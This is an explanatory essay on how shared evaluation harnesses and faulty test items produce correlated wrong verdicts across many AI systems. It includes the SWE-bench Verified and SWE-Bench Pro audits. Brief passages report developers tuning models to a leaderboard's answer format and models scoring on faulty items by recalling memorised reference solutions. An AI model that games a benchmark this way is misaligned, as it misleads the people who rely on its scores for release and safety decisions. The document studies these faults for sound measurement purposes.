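# Correlated failure when one shared evaluation harness certifies many AI systems

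## Shared evaluation harnesses and the decisions that rest on them

An evaluation harness is the software that gives an AI model its test items, collects its outputs and computes its scores. Many developers, governments and researchers use the same few harnesses, and often the same test items and graders. A grader is the rule, set of software tests, AI model or person that decides whether an output passes. Sharing them saves a lot of work, but a fault in a shared part can make the verdicts on many AI systems wrong at once. A shared error is an evaluator error that affects many systems, or many evaluators, in the same way at the same time; engineers call it a common-mode or common-cause error. The wrong verdicts that result are correlated failures, meaning that they occur together because they have one cause.

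"Evaluator" here means the whole measuring system: items, harness, grader, settings and statistical analysis. To certify an AI system is to issue a verdict that others rely on, such as a formal certificate, a release decision or a leaderboard ranking. A false pass occurs when an evaluator accepts a wrong output, and a false fail occurs when it rejects a correct one.

### One test item, from prompt to published score

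Take a multiple-choice question: which gas do plants absorb for photosynthesis? The options are (A) oxygen, (B) carbon dioxide, (C) nitrogen and (D) helium.

The harness first turns each question into a prompt by filling in a template. The template's author chose how to word the instructions, whether to put solved examples first, and whether to show the model the answer options. In the "cloze" style, the harness supplies only the question and compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the four answer texts. The other common style, which comes from the 57-subject exam MMLU, lists the options in the prompt and has the model pick a letter. Both are reasonable ways to ask. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) compares them on the harder part of ARC, a set of science questions. Mixtral-8x7B scored 56.7%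 in cloze style and 81.3% with lettered options, while GPT-NeoX-20B fell from 38.0% to 26.6%, about the score expected from guessing among four options.

Someone also has to choose how much randomness to allow in the model's output, how long the answer may run, and how many attempts count. For agents, which work through a task over many steps, the choices also include the tools and the "scaffold", the program that feeds results back to the model. These choices affect scores. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, says its scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', and thinks its system prompt, scaffold and token budget are the likely reasons.

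Suppose the model writes, "Plants take in CO2, so it's (B)." The harness has to extract an answer from that sentence. If its rule searches for the word "Answer" followed by a letter, it finds nothing and marks the item wrong. The documentation for EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness* (lm-eval) recommends reading a few outputs from closed chat models before a full run to confirm that extraction and scoring work as expected.

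A harness can easily grade a multiple-choice answer given as a letter. Free text is much harder to grade because one correct answer can be expressed in many ways. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem and point out that the best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models under test. Multiple-choice formats avoid this by restricting what the model can answer. With other formats, an evaluator can match strings against a reference answer, run software tests on code, pay experts to grade, or use another AI model as the grader.

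The way a harness averages results can change a model's score. If a model gets 60% of 1,500 questions right in one subject and 90% of 100 questions right in another, it scores 61.9% averaged over questions but 75% averaged over subjects. MMLU's official script averages over questions, and Biderman and colleagues put the effect of averaging over subjects instead at several percentage points.

Published scores usually come with few of these choices attached. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) collected results from across the field into one database, where 98% of the rows left out the platform that served the model or marked it as unknown. Its best-known example of the consequences is LLaMA 65B, for which different sources, using different harnesses, reported MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8.

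### Random error and bias

Some of the error in a score changes from run to run, and averaging repeated runs reduces it. Bias is the error that remains after averaging. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives the example of a thermometer that is perfectly consistent but always reads two degrees too high.

The photosynthesis question can supply the AI version. Say a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly on average, but in five of those 80 it puts the letter in brackets, and the extraction rule misses bracketed letters. Say also that sampling randomness moves the score by about 3 points (one standard deviation) between runs. Write $\theta$ for the true score, $b$ for the bias and $\sigma$ for the run-to-run standard deviation. If the random errors are independent, the average of $n$ runs is

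$$\bar{y} = \theta + b + \bar{e}, \qquad \mathrm{sd}(\bar{e}) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

with $\theta = 80$, $b = -5$ and $\sigma = 3$. The typical (root-mean-square) distance from the truth is $\sqrt{b^2 + \sigma^2/n}$. For one run that comes to 5.8 points, and for a hundred runs 5.0. The extra 99 runs do narrow the error bar, from 3 points to 0.3, but they narrow it around 75.

A tight confidence interval doesn't protect against a faulty extraction rule, but it is still worth having. Biderman and colleagues reproduce a comparison of models on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, in which single runs and ten-run intervals lead to very different conclusions about which model is better. By default, lm-eval instead estimates how much the score would move if somebody drew new questions from the same pool, and neither calculation accounts for the missing brackets.

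In measurement science, repeatability is how closely results agree when the same evaluator measures the same thing again, and reproducibility is how closely they agree when different evaluators measure it. Two laboratories that run the same items on the same version of a harness with the same settings are in effect using one evaluator. If both get 75, they have shown that the evaluator is repeatable, but both scores could still be five points off because of the same error in the harness.

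A real change of harness is more informative. In January 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, moved from Vivaria, a harness it had built, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives the "time horizons" of five models on the same tasks in both harnesses. A model's time horizon is roughly how long a skilled human takes to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

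| Model | Vivaria (minutes) | Inspect (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

The confidence intervals are wide (106 to 1,258 minutes for Opus 4.5 in Inspect), so most of these gaps mean little by themselves. But when METR paired the scores task by task, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. METR attributes this to the two models being somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including the prompts. On METR's newer tasks, the differences nearly disappeared, and o3 did slightly better in Inspect (119 minutes) than in Vivaria (116 minutes).

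This is decent evidence that the choice between these two harnesses has little effect on METR's results. It isn't evidence that the tasks are sound, because both harnesses ran the same ones. In the same release, METR removed 15 tasks and revised 53, in some cases because the scoring function had errors. A faulty task will usually produce the same wrong result in both harnesses.

### How far the sharing goes

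For several years the most visible shared evaluator was Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights, which ran on lm-eval. According to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page, it had evaluated over 11,000 models since 2023. In March 2025 burtenshaw, a Hugging Face staff member, announced its retirement and pointed readers to a range of community leaderboards. Biderman and colleagues describe developers who fine-tuned models to match the leaderboard's answer format, including arbitrary details such as the separator tokens in particular versions of lm-eval.

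The harness is still in use, although the leaderboard has ended. EleutherAI, the research group that maintains it, released *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026) in May. The group counts hundreds of papers that have used the harness and dozens of organisations that use it internally, including NVIDIA and Cohere. Its defaults matter because most people keep them. When the maintainers choose a default, they look first for a procedure that the people who train models agree on. They do this partly because trainers are harder to persuade than evaluators, and partly because outsiders often can't rerun the trainers' models and have to copy their set-up to get comparable numbers. The rule is sensible for comparability, but it lets the organisations being tested influence how the tests are run.

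Government AI testing has converged on Inspect, an evaluation toolkit that the UK AI Security Institute made public in May 2024. The institute uses it for nearly all its automated evaluations, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also adopted it, according to *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*, hamel.dev's notes on a talk by Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire. The institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* reported in June 2026 that more than 240 people had contributed to the code, a companion collection offered over 200 ready-made evaluations, and other government institutions had adopted the toolkit. METR calls Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations. CAISI used Inspect's built-in agent for the agent tests in its May 2026 assessment of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.

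There is some variety at this level. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes an early joint exercise in which the international network of government institutes tested a model on two platforms, Inspect and a toolkit called Moonshot. But the network, which now has ten members, also exists to spread common methods. At its July 2026 meeting in Seoul, members showed one another their tools and marked the completion of a first joint guidance document, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

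The broadest count comes from Batzner and colleagues, whose database held more than 200,000 results as of May 2026, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks in 31 reporting formats. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* gives a later total of about 230,000 results and reports that more than two dozen harnesses exist.

The 25 most-reported benchmarks account for barely a quarter of the results, and the rest come from thousands of others. Evaluations are much more concentrated by developer: five companies made 23 of the 24 most frequently evaluated systems. These figures don't measure market share, because the database contains whatever its contributors could find, and a result in it might come from a one-off experiment or be the basis of a major release.

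Which errors two organisations share also depends on which parts of the evaluator they share. METR runs its own tasks on Inspect, so a bug in how Inspect handles tool calls could affect both METR and the UK institute, while a badly written METR task would not affect the institute's results unless it borrowed that task. Two teams with unrelated harnesses can still load the same benchmark with the same wrong answer key. The number of harnesses is therefore only a rough guide to the number of independent evaluators.

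### What people do with the scores

Harness results are most often used to rank models, as in leaderboards and the comparison tables in model announcements. Governments also rank models. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the frontier, while by DeepSeek's own figures it was level with models about two months old. Much of the difference comes from the choice of benchmarks, since V4 did worse on several that DeepSeek had not reported, including two that were not fully public. An error in a ranking can mislead buyers, researchers and officials, although nobody is required to act on the ranking.

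Release and safety decisions carry more weight. OpenAI has a policy for managing severe risks from its models, called the Preparedness Framework, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes tracking and forecasting autonomous coding ability as an important part of that policy. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), which reports an audit of a successor benchmark, states that benchmark results inform the company's deployment and safety decisions, including decisions under the framework. The word "inform" leaves unclear how far one bad score could move a decision, but the statement does establish that public benchmarks, with whatever faults they have, feed into choices about what to release.

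Formal certification, where an outside body tests a frontier model and issues a certificate that the developer needs, is mostly still a proposal. The UK institute tests models before release but has no legal power to compel companies to share them (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). Private auditing is at the pilot stage. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an August 2026 trial in which the auditor AVERI tested Google's Gemini on prompts Google never saw. AVERI graded the run alone and sent Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. So certification today consists mainly of rankings and companies' decisions about their own models.

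### Why evaluators share

The LLaMA scores make a strong case for a common harness. If two harnesses can score the same model fifteen points apart, comparing scores across harnesses is nearly useless when two models differ by only five. For this reason, the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* runs every model in one uniform set-up instead of each developer's preferred scaffold. A bias in the shared harness would not change the ranking if it shifted every model's score equally. The ARC results above show that it may not, since the same change of prompt raised one model's score by 25 points and lowered another's by 11.

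Cost also encourages sharing. IBM Research reports an estimate of up to $370,000 to reproduce the results in the Every Eval Ever database, excluding agents, reasoning models and repeated runs, which need far more computation. Engineering time is extra. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, replaced its own harness with Inspect in 2024 after a three-month trial. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains that Apollo expected Inspect to gain features that would have taken Apollo months to build, such as secure sandboxes for agents, and that moving its tests into partners' frameworks had been painful.

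Outsiders can also read, rerun and repair an open harness. When the Center for AI Safety hit problems in Harbor, the shared framework it used for its coding tests, it contributed fixes that benefit every later user. Outsiders can't do this with a company's private harness, and Biderman and colleagues complain that the field has come to accept developers evaluating their own models.

Open code still needs people to check it, and that checking is hard to scale. According to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*, the ready-made collection for Inspect stopped taking new evaluation code in May 2026 because its maintainers couldn't keep up quality and compatibility in a single package. Contributors now list evaluations that live in their own repositories, and most quality checks give users information without blocking a listing.

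Apollo also published its reasons for hesitating. It worried about losing control over design decisions, carrying features it didn't need, waiting for new ones, and the weeks of work and new bugs that a migration would bring. These concerns all relate to Apollo's own use of Inspect. Apollo did not list the possibility that a defect in Inspect would distort its results and every other user's in the same direction.

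## How one evaluator error produces many wrong verdicts

The extraction rule that missed bracketed letters would not change the ranking if every model used brackets equally often, but if only one model used them, that model could rank below models it should beat.

### Four parts of a score

To keep these two cases apart, split the bias $b$ from the earlier formula in two. The score of system $s$ on evaluator $e$ is then

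$$y_{se} = \theta_s + b_e + d_{se} + \varepsilon_{se}$$

where $\theta_s$ is the system's true ability, $b_e$ is the error that the evaluator makes on every system, $d_{se}$ is the extra error for this particular pairing of system and evaluator, and $\varepsilon_{se}$ is noise that changes from run to run. The pairing errors average zero across the systems by definition, so $b_e$ is just the evaluator's average error.

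Take three invented systems and a pass mark of 70:

| System | True score | With a shared error of +6 | With pairing errors of −5, +2 and +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| B | 76 | 82 | 78 |
| C | 66 | 72 | 69 |

The shared error doesn't change the ranking, but it wrongly lets C pass. The pairing errors put B ahead of A. All three pass-or-fail verdicts are still right, though they wouldn't be if C's true score were slightly closer to the pass mark. Noise can change both the ranking and the verdicts, but repeated runs reduce it.

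In educational testing, this is the distinction between relative and absolute error. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using AI models to rate language learners, defines relative error as the part of the error that changes the rank order, and absolute error as that part plus anything that raises or lowers all the scores together. A leaderboard only needs a small relative error, but a certificate with a fixed pass mark needs a small absolute error, which includes all of $b_e$.

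When one AI model grades others, its errors often depend on which model it is grading. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used each judge model's own answers as the answer key for a multiple-choice leaderboard. Each judge inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It marked down more accurate models because it rejected their right answers to questions it had got wrong.

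### Twenty unfit systems

Suppose twenty AI systems are all unfit for release, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly passing its evaluation. In the first case, twenty independent evaluators each test a different system. In the second, a single evaluator tests all twenty, and there is a 5% chance that it has a fault that makes it pass every system.

| | Independent evaluators | One shared evaluator |
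|---|---|---|
| Expected number of wrong passes | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 64% | 5% |
| Chance of five or more | 0.3% | 5% |
| Chance of all twenty | about 1 in $10^{26}$ | 5% |
| Variance of the number | 0.95 | 19 |

The variances come from a short derivation. Let $X_i$ be 1 if system $i$ wrongly passes and 0 otherwise, with probability $q$ of being 1. Each $X_i$ has variance $q(1-q)$. If every pair of verdicts has correlation $r$, each pair has covariance $r\,q(1-q)$. The variance of a sum is the sum of the $N$ variances and the $N(N-1)$ covariances, so

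$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_i X_i\Big) = Nq(1-q) + N(N-1)\,r\,q(1-q) = Nq(1-q)\,[1+(N-1)r]$$

With $N=20$ and $q=0.05$, this gives 0.95 for $r=0$ and 19 for $r=1$. The factor in square brackets also determines the effective number of evaluators, which is the number of independent evaluators that would provide as much information as the correlated group.

Real evaluators fall somewhere between the two columns, and even a weak correlation matters when $N$ is large: $r=0.1$ nearly triples the variance, to 2.8. But $r$ alone doesn't determine how likely the worst case is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all twenty evaluators depend on one component and so give the same verdict, and that otherwise they err independently. The correlation is then 0.1, and the chance of twenty wrong passes is about 0.5%. If instead the false-pass rate varies from one batch of systems to the next, following a beta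 distribution with a mean of 5% and a spread that gives the same correlation, the chance of twenty wrong passes is about 3 in 100 million. Anyone worried about simultaneous failure therefore has to find out which parts the evaluators share.

### What grading errors do to a pass rate

Many tests consist of items that a system either passes or fails. Let $p$ be the share of a system's outputs that are really correct. Let $FN$ be the grader's false-fail rate, the share of correct outputs that it rejects, and $FP$ its false-pass rate, the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. The observed passes are the correct outputs that get through plus the wrong ones that get through:

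$$\text{observed pass rate} = p(1-FN) + (1-p)FP = FP + p\,(1-FN-FP)$$

VentureBeat reported that an audit of the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro by the startup Datacurve found a false-fail rate of 24% and a false-pass rate of 8.5%. This section uses those figures only to illustrate scale. They add up to roughly the share of all trials that the audit found misjudged (32%), so they may be shares of all trials rather than the separate rates that the formula needs.

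A system that truly solves 80% of the tasks appears to solve 62.5%, and one that solves 50% appears to solve 42.3%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to about 20 because the formula multiplies every gap by $1-0.24-0.085 = 0.675$. The grader understates both systems' scores, but it overstates the score of any system with a true rate below about 26%, because the wrong answers it accepts outnumber the right ones it rejects.

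If a regulator sets a pass mark of 60%, a system needs a true success rate of about 76% to reach it. Every system with a true rate between 60% and 76% wrongly fails, whoever built it. On a test of dangerous capabilities, where a high score is the bad outcome, the same fault can clear systems that should be flagged. A model that can do 75% of the dangerous tasks scores 59%, below a 60% danger line.

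With these rates, the formula also implies a maximum score of 76%, which a perfect system would get. But OpenAI reports a top pass rate of 80.3% on the benchmark's 731 public tasks, and solving for $p$ gives a true rate of 106%.

Sampling error in the audit, which covered 30 of the benchmark's tasks, could account for some of this. But even if the real ceiling were 80.3%, the top model would have to solve every task, which is hard to believe. More likely, one pair of error rates doesn't fit every system. VentureBeat describes a task whose tests import a helper function that only the original programmer's solution contains. An agent that wrote correct code without the function failed. A model that had seen the original solution in training might well write the function and pass. The two models would have different false-fail rates on the same task. The audit's 24% is an average over ten model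 configurations. The formula still works if each system has its own $FN_s$ and $FP_s$, but an outsider can no longer correct every system's score with the same two numbers.

### When the ranking survives

If the error rates are the same for every system, the ranking is preserved as long as $1-FN-FP$ is positive, meaning the grader is more likely to accept a correct output than a wrong one. If the factor is negative, as when someone swaps "pass" and "fail" in the scoring code, the ranking reverses, which is a severe fault but fairly easy to notice.

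Unequal error rates are harder to notice. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, gives an example in which a product change raises the true pass rate from 63% to 65%. The AI grader wrongly rejects 10% of the old version's correct outputs and 13% of the new version's, and it accepts 5% of the wrong outputs from either. The observed pass rates are 58.55% for the old version and 58.30% for the new one, so a real gain of 2 points looks like a small loss.

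In general, suppose system A is truly better than system B and the two have the same false-pass rate. The observed order reverses when

$$p_A\,(FN_A - FN_B) > (1-FN_B-FP)\,(p_A - p_B)$$

If system B solves 75% of tasks and is graded with the SWE-Bench Pro error rates, a system that solves 80% loses its 5-point lead in the measured scores when its false-fail rate is 4.2 points higher than B's.

Differences this large do occur. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two AI judges grade two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On mathematics, the factor $1-FN-FP$ was similar for the two models. On biology, one judge, Mistral Large, had a factor of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, which is not clearly better than chance. The gap was at least as wide for the other judge.

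The usual remedy is to estimate the error rates from a sample that people have labelled and then solve the formula for $p$:

$$p = \frac{\text{observed pass rate} - FP}{1-FN-FP}$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to correct for imperfect medical tests. It needs accurate error rates for each system. Labelling is expensive, so evaluators may measure the grader's error rates on one model and apply them to all. Fiedler found that doing so could produce a confident estimate that the worse model was better. The estimator's division amplifies small mismatches in the error rates when the denominator is small. In one set of simulations with a poor judge, correcting with borrowed error rates became a source of shared error and eventually did worse than not correcting at all.

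### Why more data doesn't reveal it

Adding test items, like adding runs, narrows the confidence interval but leaves it centered on the wrong score. On a 731-item test, the system that solves 80% of the tasks but scores 62.5% has a 95% confidence interval of about 3.5 points either way. Ten times as many items would cut that to 1.1 points.

Testing more systems doesn't help either. Suppose an evaluator adds 6 points to every score. Its results are the same as an accurate evaluator would produce if every system were 6 points better. In symbols, replacing each $\theta_s$ by $\theta_s + c$ and $b_e$ by $b_e - c$ leaves every score unchanged, for any $c$. No statistical analysis of that evaluator's scores alone can distinguish the two situations. Distinguishing them requires outside information, such as scores from a second evaluator without the same fault, or a reference item whose correct result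 somebody has established independently.

A long run of passes can be useful evidence that the evaluator is broken, but only if we know what share of systems ought to fail, and people normally run the evaluator to find that out. Suppose we know that 90% of systems are fit, and that there is a 5% chance that the evaluator is broken and passes everything; otherwise it makes no mistakes. If twenty systems in a row pass, the chance that it is broken rises from 5% to about 30%.

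Pairing errors survive large samples too. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 judgments by AI judges and asked how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between systems. With one judge and an unlimited number of items, that share (the reliability) can rise no higher than

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance of true ability across systems and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ is the variance of the pairing errors between systems and judges. The number of items doesn't appear. For MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, the ceiling was 0.80 with a pool of six current judges and 0.60 when Anand added three others, one of them deliberately weak. So the ceiling depends a good deal on which judges one is willing to consider. It also depends on the format: when judges picked the better of two answers instead of scoring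 each one separately, it rose to 0.99, although they then favoured whichever answer came first.

*CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes over 94% of the variance in an MT-Bench score to the choice of judge when the evaluator uses one judge and one response per question. Averaging over many questions had already made the other sources of variance small. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes the general point that error from items and repeated runs shrinks as more are added, while error from a fixed choice, such as the scoring method, shrinks only if the evaluator averages over several choices.

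### When correlation matters

In the twenty-system example, the expected number of wrong passes is one in both worlds. If each wrong pass does the same amount of harm, correlation does not change the expected harm.

Harm often grows faster than the number of failures. A hospital whose diagnostic system is faulty can switch to another supplier's, unless the same evaluator wrongly passed that one too. If harm equals the square of the number of wrong passes, expected harm is the variance of that number plus the square of its mean, which is 1.95 with independent evaluators and 20 with a shared one.

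But a shared evaluator can also be much safer than independent ones. If one dangerous model is enough to cause a catastrophe and nineteen more would add little, the risk depends on the chance of at least one wrong pass, which is 5% with a shared evaluator and 64% with independent ones. Whether correlated errors are worse than independent ones depends, I think, on whether people can fall back on another system when one fails.

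### The argument about algorithmic monoculture

The argument that sharing an algorithm is harmful in itself comes mainly from research on hiring. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defines algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The familiar worry about monoculture comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan asked whether monoculture does harm even when nothing goes wrong.

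In their model, two firms take turns, in random order, to hire one candidate each. Each firm can use its own imperfect ranking of the candidates or a shared algorithm that is somewhat more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm used its own ranking, it would get an independent assessment of the remaining candidates. Under fairly mild conditions, there is a level of algorithm accuracy at which each firm does better to use the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it. The loss can be small. It is about 4% in one of their examples, and in another, with three firms, average quality falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard model of ranking errors, there is no loss.

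This mechanism applies poorly to AI leaderboards because any number of customers can use the top-ranked model, whereas two firms can't hire the same person, so no customer has to settle for the second choice. The worry about a single disease applies to leaderboards much better.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that, in a broader version of the hiring model, total quality is always at least half of the best achievable when firms choose their own sources of advice. The proof assumes, roughly, that each source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If sources can violate that condition by any amount, the loss can grow without limit. A grader with large enough pairing errors violates the condition for the pairs of systems whose order it reverses.

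*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) examines cases where every decision-maker fails the same person, such as an applicant whom every employer rejects. It divides the observed rate of these shared failures by the rate expected if the decision-makers failed independently. For two of the unfit systems above, counting a wrong pass as a failure, this ratio is 1 with independent evaluators and $0.05/0.05^2 = 20$ with a shared one.

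One hypothesis is that sharing components makes correlated failures more common. Sharing training data reliably increased them on three datasets. Building on the same pretrained model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it. Shared components are therefore a reason to suspect correlated errors, but someone still has to measure whether the errors are correlated.

Raghavan has since become one of the main critics of the exclusion argument. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if 100 candidates apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without a job however the firms rank them, so a shared algorithm changes only which ten. They also note that a single algorithm makes discrimination easier to trace and fix, which resembles the case for an open harness that outsiders can repair.

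The reply works for hiring because the number of jobs is fixed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that it fails for film awards, since every jury can honour the same actor. Certification is more like the awards because an evaluator can pass or fail any number of systems, so one fault can change how many pass.

Using several evaluators can be less safe than sharing one. Suppose five independent evaluators each have a 5% chance of passing an unfit system. If the developer needs only one pass and can try all five, the chance of getting it rises from 5% with a single evaluator to 23%. If the developer needs all five passes, the chance is about 3 in 10 million, but a fit system that each evaluator wrongly fails 5% of the time has a 23% chance of rejection.

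Those figures assume independence, but different AI models aren't independent of one another. Kim and colleagues simulated twenty firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of the models' agreement is legitimate, since some applicants are a poor fit, but the study also found that the models' errors were correlated.

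Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining many algorithms into one that everybody uses. In their simulations of hiring, a shared average of all the firms' estimates beat both separate estimates and an ordinary shared algorithm. For AI evaluation, that would mean a shared harness that averages the scores of several graders. Averaging cancels only the errors on which the graders differ, so if they all use the same wrong answer key, the average is wrong too.

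## Faulty test items: the SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro audits

The most widely reported coding benchmarks grade AI models using software tests that programmers wrote for their own projects. Audits in 2026 found faults in many of these tests, first in SWE-bench Verified and then in SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as its replacement.

### From an old bug fix to a test item

SWE-bench came out in 2023 and draws its items from twelve open-source Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each item begins with an issue, a bug report or request posted about the project. A programmer later resolved the issue by submitting a code change (a pull request) along with tests. The benchmark restores the project to its state before the change and gives the AI model the text of the issue. The model writes a fix, or "patch", without seeing the tests.

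Two groups of tests then check the patch, and the model gets credit only if the patch passes every test. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass once the programmer's own fix (the reference solution) is in place. Tests in the second group pass both before and after that fix, so they catch patches that break something else.

One example is an item from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. One of SymPy's functions finds the numbers $x$ for which $x^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder on division by $p$. A user reported that it missed the solution $x=0$ whenever $p$ divides $a$, for example with $n=5$, $a=17^2$ and $p=17$. The programmer who fixed this resolved two other issues in the same pull request, which also extended the function to values of $p$ that aren't prime. The item's description covers only the reported issue, but its tests come from the whole pull request. OpenAI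 found that models often fixed the reported bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

OpenAI now calls this an underspecified prompt, and its audits found three other kinds of fault. Overly strict tests require an irrelevant detail of the reference solution. In an item from the code checker Pylint, for example, the tests import a function, `get_annotation`, that the issue never mentions. A misleading prompt points the model away from what the tests require. In one item, the prompt's examples have a single leading space, but the hidden tests expect two. Weak tests check too little. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes an item that asks for a new cache but tests only how the cache handles errors, so a cache that never stores or finds anything would pass. Weak tests produce false passes, and the other faults mostly produce false fails.

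Building a benchmark from pull requests makes such faults likely. OpenAI points out that programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with the project's maintainers. A test can be good for that purpose and still be unfair to someone who has seen only the issue.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audits 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a similar collection that also grades patches with tests that the old code fails. Two AI systems looked for tests that require something the task description leaves out. To confirm each suspected case, they wrote a patch that follows the description but differs from the reference solution in the disputed detail, and then ran the tests on it. The audit classified 1,091 tasks (48%) as rejecting valid fixes, and both systems agreed on 963 of them. This is good evidence that the tests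 can reject a correct patch, but weaker evidence of how often they do, because an AI trying to make a test fail may write a patch that an ordinary solver wouldn't.

### The February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI had already tried to remove these faults. In 2024 it had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three engineers per problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The best score on this set later rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the slow progress was due to the models or the tests.

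OpenAI picked the 138 problems (27.6% of SWE-bench Verified) that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems: overly strict tests in 35.5%, tests for functionality missing from the description in 18.8%, and other faults in 5.1%.

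That comes to about 82 problems. If the reviewers were right, at least $82/500 = 16.4\%$ of the whole benchmark is faulty. The full share depends on the 362 problems that nobody audited. If a share $u$ of those is also faulty, then

$$\text{faulty share of the benchmark} = \frac{82 + 362u}{500}$$

This is 16.4% with $u=0$ and 23.6% with $u=10\%$. It reaches 59.4% only if the unaudited problems are faulty as often as the audited ones, and they probably aren't. OpenAI chose the 138 audited problems because o3 often failed them, and a test that rejects correct patches is one cause of failure. Such tests should be much rarer among problems that o3 reliably passed.

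Weak tests, by contrast, make a problem easier to pass, so a search among failures tends to miss them. *SWE-ABS* (2026) instead ran strengthened tests on 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, all from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. That figure may be too high. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that tests strengthened in this way can encode incidental details of the reference solution and so reject correct patches.

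The two kinds of error could cancel out. Suppose a fifth of the passes behind a score of 80.9% are false, which leaves about 65% of the problems solved. If the same model also wrote correct patches for all 82 faulty problems and the tests rejected every one, its true score would be about 81%. This case is extreme, but it shows that a plausible total is weak evidence that the individual verdicts are correct.

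If all 82 faulty problems were impossible, no model could legitimately score above 83.6%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter that isn't in the problem description, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django 4.1. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points on the 500-problem test, slightly more than the top score had gained in six months. The faulty items therefore also cause pairing errors, which favour models that were trained on the answers.

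OpenAI also had GPT-5 try to get three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to reveal benchmark material. All three reproduced parts of some reference solutions or problem descriptions. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other developers do the same.

### The replacement had the same faults

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI, as a substitute. Its 731 public tasks come from eleven projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Scale AI again took the tasks from past changes and used the tests from those changes for grading. It also added human-written requirements to each task, which should have helped with underspecified prompts. But OpenAI's evidence for SWE-Bench Pro concerned memorisation, not whether the hidden tests were fair. When OpenAI probed models for memorisation, it found fewer and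 milder cases, and no model could recite a complete reference solution.

In July 2026, after the best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, OpenAI also published an audit of that benchmark. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, which were then reviewed in two separate ways. In one review, AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 tasks were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers looked at each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and retracted its recommendation.

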